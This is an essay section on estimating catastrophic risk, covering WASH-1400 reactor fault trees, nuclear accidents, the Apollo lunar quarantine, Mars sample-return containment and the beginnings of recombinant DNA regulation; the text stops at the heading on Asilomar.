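In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability of a major accident properly. Some of its leaders hoped his study would supersede WASH-740. The work took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had broken up the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400.

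Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones, so it used two kinds of diagram to calculate the chance from the failure rates of parts such as valves. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts with known failure rates.

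The study illustrates a fault tree with the loss of electricity to the safety systems. They need alternating current to run the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either one disables them, so their probabilities add:

0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

The plant loses alternating current only if both the outside grid and its own diesel generators fail, so those probabilities multiply. If the grid failed 2% of the time and the diesels 5% of the time, the probability of losing both would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

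An event tree then links such systems into an accident. The team expected a plant to lose the grid in a way that shut down the reactor about 0.2 times a year. The backup pumps that supply water to carry off the remaining heat would then fail 0.00015 of the time, and the chance of not getting the grid back within about an hour was 0.2. The core would melt this way with a frequency of

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year,

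or once in about 170,000 reactor-years.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the right answer only if each one accounts for the failures before it. The backup pumps have a 0.00004 probability of failing when the grid is working. They fail nearly four times as often when it is down, because some of them then depend on the diesel generators, and two reactors at this plant shared one of those generators. Using the lower figure for a grid failure would have underestimated the danger by a factor of almost four.

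A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several parts at once. Overlooking such events can make risk estimates absurdly low. When regulators asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown might fail when needed, General Electric put the odds of the resulting accident at less than one in 400 trillion, although a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Independent experts in three countries put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

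Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the important accident sequences and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. By then American reactors of this kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which rules out only melt rates above 1.5% per reactor per year. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore came from the team's event and fault trees. Many of the inputs to those trees came by analogy from coal-fired power stations and chemical works, and the failure rates of single parts were typically uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

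The estimate was 50 times worse than the one in a million that many in the industry had taken for granted. The cause was also a surprise. In pressurised-water reactors, the commonest American type, small leaks turned out to matter more than the giant pipe break around which engineers had designed the plants:

| Width of the break | Chance of the break, per reactor-year | Chance that it leads to a melted core, per reactor-year |
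|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
| Half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million |

Small breaks are more common than large ones, and the emergency pumps that handle them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. Operator mistakes also mattered because someone had to reset the valves correctly after a break for long-term cooling.

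Few people read that far. The executive summary told the public that accidents at a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteorite strike, and that most meltdowns would kill nobody. It compared calculated risks for reactors with figures for air crashes and fires that came from counting real events, but gave little sense of how much less certain the calculated risks were.

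### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis, with both past critics and past defenders as members. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error, about a factor of five either way, were too narrow.

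They found that the report used too little data and some wrong statistical methods, and that it treated common-cause failures poorly. They also found it so hard to follow that outsiders could hardly check it. They doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. According to an NRC timeline, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal in 1975 while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

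Some of the study's errors overstated the risk. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising, even though improvising had helped at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues also judged the tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, chiefly to find out which weaknesses mattered most. They wrote that no tree can be complete, but that a tree is still useful for comparing the dangers it includes. They complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to the study's findings on small leaks, minor upsets and human error.

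In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, a statement that the anti-nuclear group WISE International still quotes. The industry disagreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low, though it conceded that their margins of error were far too small.

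### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

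The accident combined a small leak with human error, which Rasmussen's trees had identified as possible. In a near miss eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake but caught it in time. No effective warning reached Three Mile Island. Engineers knew about the danger, but the rules, research and operator training still centred on the large break.

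The containment building at Three Mile Island held when hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside it, and the pressure reached only about half of what the building could take. Hans Bethe estimated that the iodine released was about a millionth of what later escaped from Chernobyl (*Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems*). This is the clearest case in which a safeguard designed before anyone had seen the disaster worked when the disaster came. But it was not a full test, because the operators restored cooling before the molten fuel could get through the steel vessel, so the building never had to withstand the China syndrome.

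One accident can say only so much about a rate. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years with the largest American reactors by 1978. At one in 20,000, the chance of a melted core in that time was

300 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The accident counts as a core melt even though only half the core melted, because Rasmussen's team treated any partial melting as total. If the true rate was one in 4,000, the top of the study's margin of error, the chance of a melt by then was about 7%. At one in 2,000 it was 14%, so the accident made that rate about nine times more credible relative to one in 20,000. The accident was much stronger evidence against the more optimistic estimates. If the industry's reviewers were right that the study's figure was 12 times too high, the chance was about one in 800, and at the older estimate of one in a million it was about one in 3,300.

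After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC reviewed how it regulated. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how officials and companies wrote much stricter standards for running plants. Companies trained operators on full simulators, fitted instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open, and rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first working out the cause. They also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate reports of near misses. The NRC brought the findings of WASH-1400 into its rules and required evacuation plans for the surrounding area.

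### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the count so far

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was the kind McCullough and colleagues had warned about 31 years earlier. Its power tended to rise as more of its cooling water turned to steam. It also had no containment building, so the explosion threw fission products straight into the air.

At Fukushima in Japan, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded the diesel generators. Multiplying the probabilities of these two failures, as an analyst does in a fault tree, would have understated the risk because the earthquake caused both. The true probability of losing both power sources was close to that of the wave. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and tidal waves but expected them to add little to the risk. The chain reaction had stopped, but the fission products kept producing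 heat as they decayed. Crews eventually pumped in seawater with fire engines, but three cores melted and the containments leaked. WASH-1400 had noted that boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, have smaller containments, which gas from a melting core would probably burst.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) lists three to five core-damage events worldwide, depending on whether Fukushima counts once or three times, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's figure would predict 0.5 to 0.75 events. About 400 reactors have kept running since then without another meltdown, which brings the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years and the predicted number of events to one.

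The estimate predicted one accident, and three occurred. If the estimate were right, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Excluding Chernobyl, a reactor type the study did not cover, leaves two accidents, and two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The estimate for core melts was therefore probably too low by a factor of a few, which is respectable for a calculation made before the accidents. Later estimates of large releases were much less accurate. The most cautious industry figure, one in 100,000 reactor-years, implied about 0.1 large releases worldwide by 2012, but between two and four had occurred.

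The number of accidents is also a poor guide to the size of the losses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, found that costly accidents per reactor had become rarer since the 1970s. But Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage, so the average loss calculated from the record up to 2010 would have been less than half the average with Fukushima included.

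## Quarantine for samples from the Moon and Mars

NASA's engineers had to guard against back contamination, which means harm to Earth from organisms brought back from another world. Unlike reactor engineers, who knew what their barriers had to contain, they had to plan for organisms that nobody could describe and that probably did not exist.

In the late 1950s only a few scientists took the risk of contamination seriously. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, warned that spacecraft could carry microbes to other worlds and back. Carl Sagan, then a young astronomer, thought microbes might live just under the Moon's surface. In *A lunar pandemic* (2021), the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot traces Sagan's concern to his student days, when he learned how European explorers had carried measles and smallpox to peoples with no immunity.

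A lunar organism might infect people, animals or crops. It might also multiply in Earth's mild conditions and crowd out native life, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. Infection was less plausible, because most parasites evolve alongside their hosts and a lunar microbe would have had no earlier contact with life on Earth. Overgrowth required only that the organism could feed here and that nothing could keep it in check.

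### How the worry became a condition of the landing

The Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, recommended precautions in 1960 and again in 1962. NASA took little notice. According to Apollo Explorer's history of the Moon landings, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, one reason was that nobody at the agency represented the life sciences.

Politicians were harder to ignore. In April 1963 Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked NASA officials at a budget hearing about a biological threat from the Moon, and they promised to study it. That month President Kennedy signed a memorandum, NSAM-235, requiring any federal agency planning a large experiment with possible lasting effects on the environment to tell the president's science adviser well in advance. The rule applied even if the agency was sure fears of such effects were baseless.

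In July 1964 the board held a conference on back contamination with NASA, the Public Health Service and officials responsible for farming and wildlife. They concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon, and that failing to find any would not prove there was none. An anonymous reader at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside the sentence about negative evidence. The participants also recommended isolating the spacecraft and samples and holding the astronauts in strict quarantine for at least three weeks.

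The reasoning mocked in the joke has a real weakness, since it would also justify precautions against anything that nobody has disproved. But lunar microbes were more plausible than witches. Some bacteria on Earth form spores that survive extreme cold and dryness, and a spacecraft-sterilisation expert at Lockheed pointed out that debris from space, possibly carrying living things, had been hitting the Moon all along.

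NASA discovered how serious the health officials were in September 1965. Elbert King, a geologist in Houston, told them that the lunar surface was about as sterile as a surface could be, because it had no air or water and was exposed to harsh ultraviolet light, particles from the Sun and extreme swings in temperature. James Goddard, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in a sheltered spot, and nobody could. When the Houston staff asked whether immigration officers would admit astronauts who had come home the way earlier crews did, the Public Health Service said no.

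That refusal had legal force because the Public Health Service could keep communicable diseases out of the country, the Department of Agriculture claimed authority over threats to plants and livestock, and the Department of the Interior had a duty to protect fish and wildlife. In early 1966 these agencies joined NASA and the National Academy of Sciences in an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. NASA had proposed an advisory committee, but the regulators made NASA drop the word "advisory".

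The regulators gave up much of their power over the Moon programme in August 1967. According to Carter, they agreed to do nothing that would affect the programme unless every agency on the committee agreed, which gave NASA, as a member, a veto. NASA promised to consult the other agencies before weakening containment, except when the safety of the mission required it. Quarantine remained a condition of the landing, but NASA largely decided which measures were sufficient.

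### Congress and the cost

NASA asked Congress in February 1966 for $9.1 million to build the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where it would house the returning crew and test their samples. Representative James Fulton of Pennsylvania thought existing laboratories could do the work, and a House subcommittee rejected the request. NASA then sent a team to inspect eight possible sites, and the team reported that converting any of them would cost more than a new building.

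At a second hearing George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, gave the odds of one in a hundred million that NASA later became known for. A few months afterwards he told another subcommittee that biologists' best estimate was one in a billion. He cited no new evidence for the tenfold change. With about 3.5 billion people alive, and on the extreme assumption that a lunar germ would kill everyone, the first figure gives an expected loss of

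0.00000001 × 3,500,000,000 = 35 deaths,

and the second gives 3.5. No member of Congress wanted to go on record against protecting the Earth, and in August 1966 both houses approved $8.1 million.

Accounts of what the quarantine cost range from a few million dollars to more than a hundred million. Most of the differences disappear once it is clear what each figure covers:

| Figure | What it covers |
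|---|---|
| $2.5 million | A minimal quarantine station, suggested by the Space Science Board in January 1965 |
| Over $23 million | An early Houston design, after planners added biological containment |
| $50 million | Goddard's estimate of what the whole quarantine programme might cost, made in September 1965 |
| $9.1 million | The building NASA asked for; an earlier version had cost $6.5 million, and quarantine accounted for the increase |
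| $8.1 million | What Congress approved for the building |
| $7 million | Special equipment for the laboratories, as planned in 1965 |
| $1.6 million a year | Running costs, as planned in 1965 |

The building and its equipment therefore cost about $15 million at the prices of the time, before overruns, or 0.3% of the budget NASA sought for 1967. Prices have since risen about tenfold, so the $8.1 million building would cost about $80 million today, not far from the roughly $100 million Syfy gives for the laboratory. Fast Company Middle East's *NASA's Apollo 11 moon quarantine was hiding a dangerous secret* gives well over $100 million for all the work against contamination, apparently also in today's dollars.

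If the quarantine had been certain to work, spending $15 million to avoid 35 expected deaths would have cost about $430,000 per life saved, or some $4.3 million in today's money. American regulators now accept costs of around $10 million per life, so the laboratory was good value on Mueller's first estimate. If the risk was one in a billion, it would have cost $43 million per life in today's money, and more if the barriers leaked.

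### From the lunar surface to the ship

Containment began on the Moon, where NASA told the astronauts to brush their suits and kick the ladder to knock off dust before climbing back into the lunar module. They were to vacuum the cabin and leave behind any equipment they did not need. When they rejoined the command module, the craft that would take them home, gas would flow from it into the lunar module to hold back floating dust. During the journey, filters meant to absorb carbon dioxide would also trap particles the size of bacteria. Houston's engineers argued that by splashdown only the astronauts themselves could still be carrying germs.

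The plan depended on controlling the dust. Carter writes that the crew of Apollo 11 noticed very little loose material in the lunar module. Using NASA's archives, Degroot (2023) found in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* that the dust was everywhere, and that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin slept in their helmets and gloves because it irritated their skin and lungs. Both accounts agree that the men breathed it in, and Armstrong reported that it smelled like wet gunpowder. If the dust had carried an infectious germ, they would have caught it before leaving the Moon.

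The command module opened a vent to the atmosphere at about 10,000 feet above the Pacific. The interagency committee had objected to this in 1968. NASA considered filtering the outgoing air but decided that the filter, at 30 pounds, would be too heavy.

The sea landing caused a bigger dispute. The original plan was to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew inside, and open it only after connecting it to a quarantine chamber. In October 1966 NASA found that no carrier had a crane rated to lift the occupied capsule in heavy seas, so the astronauts would have to open the hatch while afloat.

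The committee asked for at least a filter on the vent that supplied fresh air after landing. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, replied that a filter would let carbon dioxide build up to dangerous levels and make the cabin unbearably hot within about ten minutes. He also refused to have his crew hoisted aboard. He had reason to be cautious, because Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank.

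Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy on the committee, said that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. David Sencer, the committee's chairman, wrote to the head of NASA in April 1969 to protest. According to Apollo Explorer, the committee had considered recommending that the first landing be delayed. The committee decided instead to ask for a filter on later missions, and on the first only if that would not delay the launch.

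As a compromise, the astronauts wore biological isolation garments, nylon suits with a respirator that filtered the air they breathed out. NASA said the filters stopped 99.98% of particles 0.3 microns (0.0003 mm) across. Swimmers passed the suits into the capsule, disinfected the area around the hatch, sprayed the astronauts with bleach and later sank the raft. When the astronauts undressed, they found salt water inside the suits, which suggests that microbes could have got out.

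A helicopter took the astronauts to the USS Hornet. From there they went to Houston in a converted travel trailer with a doctor and a technician. Fans kept the air pressure inside slightly low so that a leak would draw air in, and filters cleaned the air leaving the trailer. The trailer was probably the most reliable part of the quarantine, but by the time the astronauts entered it, they had already opened their spacecraft at sea.

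### Inside the laboratory

The receiving laboratory used two barriers. Technicians handled lunar material inside gastight cabinets, using rubber gloves fixed to the walls. The rooms around the cabinets had lower air pressure than the corridors, so that air would flow inwards through any gap. The staff filtered and burned the exhaust air and sterilised liquid waste with steam. They opened the boxes of rock in a separate vacuum chamber, which was supposed to preserve the samples as they had been on the Moon.

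The outside air pressed hard on the vacuum chamber's gloves, and the chamber broke down repeatedly in rehearsals. In December 1968 an inspection team under John Hodge listed 140 faults in the whole laboratory. During a month-long rehearsal the following March, every one of the laboratories had at least one break in containment and, according to Degroot, every mouse died.

Hodge suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which spreads easily through the air and is seldom fatal. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the interagency committee advised against using a dangerous organism. An accident might have made thousands of people ill just before the landing. Without the test, however, NASA had very little evidence that the laboratory could contain a live infectious microbe. Testing with a harmless spore-forming bacterium would have provided much of that evidence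 at far less risk. NASA already had cause for concern, because a filter had let mock contaminants out into the car park during a test in February.

The last rehearsal took place in June. The National Research Council's *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* (2002) reports that technical staff thought it had gone no better than the one in March. A senior manager temporarily running the laboratory declared the rehearsal a success and certified the building. Nobody inspected the final repairs independently. Managers signed statements that their own areas were ready, and the last statement was signed less than a day before splashdown.

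The failures continued after the samples arrived. A photographic technician who was already in quarantine picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand black with dust. A glove tore in the vacuum system, exposing two more technicians, and a leaking steriliser exposed another four.

Sources differ on how many people these accidents affected. Apollo Explorer reports that six technicians were sent into quarantine after the glove and steriliser failures. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, a New York Times report on Degroot's study, says that 24 workers were exposed. The larger figure may include people whose quarantine was planned, since the five men from the trailer, twelve support staff who had moved in beforehand and the six technicians add up to 23.

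In December 1969, while staff were examining the Apollo 12 samples, a cut glove sent 11 people into quarantine. Others who had been in the area ran off before the guards arrived. NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a presentation by people who had worked on the quarantine, nevertheless states that no spill ever compromised containment. That is true only if quarantining exposed workers counts as containment, and even then it isn't true for those who ran off.

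NASA deliberately left one weakness in the quarantine. Its planning rules put human life ahead of quarantine, so staff would have taken a critically ill astronaut to an ordinary hospital. If a deadly lunar germ had caused the illness, the astronaut could have exposed the hospital's other patients to it.

### Twenty-one days, and what the tests could find

The committee chose 21 days because most known infections cause symptoms within that time. It was reasoning by analogy with diseases on Earth, but even some of those take longer to appear, often months for rabies and usually years for leprosy. The committee released the crew of Apollo 11 on the evening of 10 August 1969, when none of them had shown any sign of illness. The samples stayed in quarantine until September because the biological tests took longer.

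In 1967 the committee planned to use 1.2 kilograms of lunar material for these tests, 5% of the expected 24 kilograms. Geologists thought this would waste irreplaceable rock. The committee had already cut the programme by deciding to look only for infectious organisms rather than for life of any kind. After Apollo 11, several hundred grams were pooled for testing on animals and plants. *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, put the usual requirement at about 500 grams.

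They exposed living things to the dust in whatever way seemed most likely to cause infection:

- Mice and quail received injections of it, and insects ate it in their food. For oysters, technicians drilled a small hole in the shell and put the dust inside.
- Seeds and seedlings of crops such as wheat, tomato and tobacco grew in contact with it, as did ferns, algae and isolated plant cells.
- Human, monkey, pig, cow, duck and fish cells received liquid that had been mixed with it, to reveal any virus that could multiply.
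- Dishes of nutrients held samples at four temperatures, from 4°C to 55°C, in air, in nitrogen and in air with added carbon dioxide, in case something grew.

No disease appeared in the organisms exposed to lunar dust. Some plants grew better than usual because the dust supplied minerals, and tobacco cells made about 30% more of one form of chlorophyll. Many oysters died in the tests after Apollo 11 and Apollo 14, but so did oysters that had received no lunar dust. Several fish died after a bleach spill. A mixture taken from two Apollo 11 core tubes killed every species of bacteria tested with it. Taylor and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with other parts of the cores and never found the cause.

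The tests left 35 kinds of plant and 15 kinds of animal unharmed. Even if those 50 species had been a random sample of life on Earth, the result would still have been consistent, by the rule of three, with a lunar germ that could attack up to 6% of species. The tests also showed little about overgrowth, since an organism might grow well in seawater but in none of the dishes. Most soil bacteria, for example, will not grow on standard laboratory nutrients. The tests were good evidence against a fast, aggressive infection but much weaker evidence against the other hazards feared at the 1964 conference.

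The committee kept the quarantine for Apollo 12 but let the crew replace the isolation suits with ordinary flight suits and respirators. By January 1970 it was ready to end crew quarantine. The Space Science Board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, because that mission was going to the highlands and the first two crews had sampled only the dark plains. After an explosion stopped Apollo 13 from landing, NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, which would drill deeper. When samples from this third landing also tested negative, NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971.

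By then it had three sets of negative tests and direct measurements of how dry and barren the Moon is. Those measurements mattered more than the astronauts' good health because they were evidence of whether anything could live there. But the laboratory also found a common human mouth bacterium inside a camera that Apollo 12 had brought back from Surveyor 3, an unmanned probe that had spent two and a half years on the Moon. Many people took this to mean that bacteria could survive on the Moon. Degroot thinks the laboratory's standards were so lax that the bacteria may have come from its own staff.

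### Whether the quarantine failed

The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002), written to help plan for Mars, praises how NASA distributed the rocks but judges the quarantine a failure. It concludes that if the samples had carried lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It also says that many breaches in the laboratory went unreported. The scientists there were sure that the Moon was sterile, and they saw little reason to follow strict rules in Houston when the capsule had already been open to the sea.

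Degroot reaches a similar verdict, writing that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". He also accuses NASA officials of dishonesty. In his account, they knew that the quarantine probably would not stop a lunar microbe, but they assured the public that it would and kept most of the laboratory's failures quiet. Participants in the 1964 conference had doubted that any barrier could hold for ever, and hoped to slow an organism's escape until scientists could develop a defence.

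The quarantine looks somewhat better when judged by that more modest aim. Even a leaky quarantine might have helped against a disease that passed from person to person, because doctors would have seen the astronauts fall ill before they went home. But once the hatch opened, it could not have contained an organism able to live in seawater. Carter, who once worked in the laboratory, thinks the laboratory functioned well during the mission, but that judgement covers only what happened after the rocks reached Houston.

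NASA's defenders reply that it had been ordered to land on the Moon by the end of the decade and bring the crew back alive, and the National Research Council accepts that this was its job. The danger to the crew was also much better documented than the danger from the Moon. But Mueller's odds make the choice harder to defend. The expected loss from a lunar germ was 35 lives on his first figure and 3.5 on his second, and the capsule held three people. If officials had believed either figure, and if sealing the capsule would have kept the germ in, they should have accepted considerable danger to the astronauts to seal it. More likely, they gave Congress a small number and privately treated it as zero. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's flight controllers, later called the whole programme "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory".

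The short schedule weakened the quarantine as much as disbelief in the hazard did. NASA spent two years planning the laboratory and included quarantine only in the second, then spent one year building it and two years hiring and training staff. The National Research Council found widespread agreement that this was too little time. Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have seen the need in 1961. If NASA had started then, engineers could have designed the capsule around containment, while adding a crane fitting or a 30-pound filter was still a minor change.

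### A numerical target for Mars

Life is more plausible on Mars than on the Moon. Mars had rivers and lakes billions of years ago, and microbes might survive underground. A robotic sample-return mission also avoids the worst conflict of the Apollo years, between maintaining quarantine and rescuing the crew, because it carries no crew.

*Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* (European Science Foundation, 2012) recommended that the chance of a Mars sample mission releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 microns or more across should be below one in a million. Earlier plans had used the same probability with a larger particle size, 0.2 microns, about the smallest that biologists in the 1990s thought a free-living cell could be. Researchers had since found smaller microbes, as well as gene transfer agents, virus-like particles about 0.03 microns across that some bacteria use to pass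 genes to one another. The foundation's experts set their limit below the size of these agents. If engineers could not meet it, the experts would tolerate the release of a particle up to 0.05 microns across, but no larger.

The size limit is therefore based on biology, though only the biology of Earth. Planners had no such basis for the one-in-a-million target, because nobody could calculate the chance that Mars has life or that it would do harm here. They adopted a figure like those other regulators use for very small risks. The target limits the chance of a leak rather than the chance of a disaster. If any leak were sure to kill everyone alive, it would permit 8,000 expected deaths. The target is much easier to accept if the samples probably contain no life and Martian life would probably be harmless.

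Nobody can confirm such a target by trial. By the rule of three it would take three million returns without a leak. Engineers instead divide the journey into steps and combine the chances of failure in a fault tree, as reactor analysts do. Three barriers that each fail once in a hundred times would meet the target, because

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

and 300 successful tests of each barrier would be enough to support its figure. As with reactors, though, a single event such as a hard crash could break all three at once.

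NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles from the solar wind, crashed in this way in 2004. It hit the Utah desert at about 300 kilometres an hour because its parachutes never opened. The sensors that should have triggered them had all been installed upside down, so the spares failed too. NASA later designed a capsule for Mars samples with no parachute, which removed parachute failures from the fault tree. Engineers intended the capsule to hit the ground at full speed with its contents still sealed. They also planned to seal the sample tubes inside further containers in space and sterilise any Martian dust on the outside.

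Some critics think these precautions are unnecessary because asteroid impacts on Mars already send rocks to Earth, where collectors have found several hundred. The comparison is fair for hardy organisms deep inside a rock, but most of those rocks were exposed to radiation in space for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. A spacecraft would deliver fresh material in sealed tubes within a few years.

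### Deciding when a Mars sample is safe

In 2022 a working group of the Committee on Space Research, the international body that sets guidelines for planetary protection, published a framework for deciding whether samples from Mars can leave containment. Under the framework, scientists test only whether a sample contains Martian life. The group had set out to test whether Martian material could harm the Earth, but it dropped that question because nobody can reliably predict what a new species will do in a new environment, even when the species comes from Earth.

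The test starts from the assumption that life is present and looks for evidence strong enough to overturn it. It uses Bayesian statistics, which update a probability after each result. Suppose scientists begin with a 50% chance that a sample contains life, and each test would detect that life nine times out of ten and never give a false alarm. One negative result would lower the chance to about 9%, a second to 1% and a third to 0.1%. It would take six negative results to lower the chance to one in a million.

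Those figures assume that each test could detect life that the others missed. If Martian life used a chemistry that none of the instruments could recognise, repeating the tests would add no evidence that the samples were lifeless. The framework therefore looks for several kinds of evidence, including molecules that are active in living things but cannot reproduce. If the results cannot exclude life, the samples stay in containment while experts review what to do. Researchers published a detailed test protocol for Mars samples in 2026.

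This avoids a weakness in the Apollo tests, which could only show that lunar dust had not harmed the species tested. But it may be hard to pass. Scientists want these samples because they might contain signs of life, and an ambiguous result could keep the samples in containment for years. Sterilising pieces with heat or radiation would let other laboratories work on them sooner, but would destroy some of the evidence.

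### The missions now planned

The samples that NASA and the European Space Agency hoped to test are still on Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover has been filling tubes with rock and soil since 2021, but by 2024 the estimated cost of fetching them had risen to as much as $11 billion, with a return as late as 2040. In January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme but kept some money for developing related technology.

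China may therefore be the first to face the problem. Its space agency plans to launch Tianwen-3 in about 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams of Martian material in about 2031. The lander is meant to drill two metres down, where any microbes would have some shelter from radiation. That improves the chance of finding life and makes containment more important. Chinese scientists say they will follow the international guidelines, keep the samples in a purpose-built high-containment laboratory near the city of Hefei, and release material only after safety tests.

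About five years remain before those samples are due, roughly as long as NASA had to plan, build and staff its laboratory in Houston. China can draw on decades of experience from laboratories that handle the deadliest known germs. Even so, the National Research Council's 2002 advice still applies: the equipment should be simple, the staff should be convinced that the rules matter, and mission managers should not be able to overrule containment to save time.

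In May 2026 the biosecurity specialist Frederick Moxley and the ecologist Anthony Ricciardi proposed in the journal *Ambio* that samples be quarantined in a laboratory at NASA's planned Moon base rather than on Earth. According to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*, robots would do all the handling, and nothing would travel on to Earth until tests confirmed it was sterile.

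Moxley and Ricciardi concede that the danger may seem improbable and call its true probability "largely unknowable". They argue by analogy with invasive species, which have often spread uncontrollably after people moved them to a new place. They also point to bacteria on the International Space Station that developed resistance to several drugs, and warn that astronauts could bring home altered versions of Earth's germs. The analogy with invasive species is strongest for organisms that share Earth's chemistry and weaker for Martian life, which might be unable to use anything it found here.

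A laboratory on the Moon would remove the most dangerous step, which is bringing untested material through Earth's atmosphere. But robots would have to do delicate work a quarter of a million miles from the nearest repair facility. Even trained people in Houston struggled with gloves and a vacuum chamber. NASA considered a quarantine station in Earth orbit in a 1981 report but never built it. Tianwen-3 is due back before a lunar laboratory is likely to exist.

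## Rules for recombinant DNA, from 1974

Biologists who began joining genes from different species in the early 1970s faced unknown organisms, as NASA had. NASA could not choose the organism it was trying to contain, but the biologists were making theirs, so they could weaken the organisms as well as contain them.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from two organisms and joining them in a test tube. They then put the joined molecule into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

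Researchers usually put recombinant DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which worried people because many strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. An *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus, or the gene for a poison such as botulinum toxin, might infect a laboratory worker, pass its new genes to other gut bacteria and spread to other people. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious", as Cobb (2025) recalls in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

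### The experiment Berg called off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to use a monkey virus called SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a new graduate student in his group, also wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. That June she described the plans on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes into "a bug that grows in your gut", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, during the controversy that followed.

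Some evidence suggested that SV40 was harmless to people. It had contaminated early polio vaccines, so doctors had unknowingly injected it into millions of people in the 1950s. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, her guide to the later rules, the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer reported no sign that it had hurt them (Singer, 1977). But cancers can take decades to appear, and a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes might expose people to them for years rather than once.

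Berg asked other scientists what they thought. At a summer school in Sicily that year, about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight over beer, as he recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. His group later joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but he decided not to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*.

Very few laboratories could have done the experiment until 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from almost any two organisms. Grace (2015), in the case study *The Asilomar Conference*, describes how the audience's excitement turned almost at once into concern. The attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to chair a committee.

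### The moratorium and Asilomar

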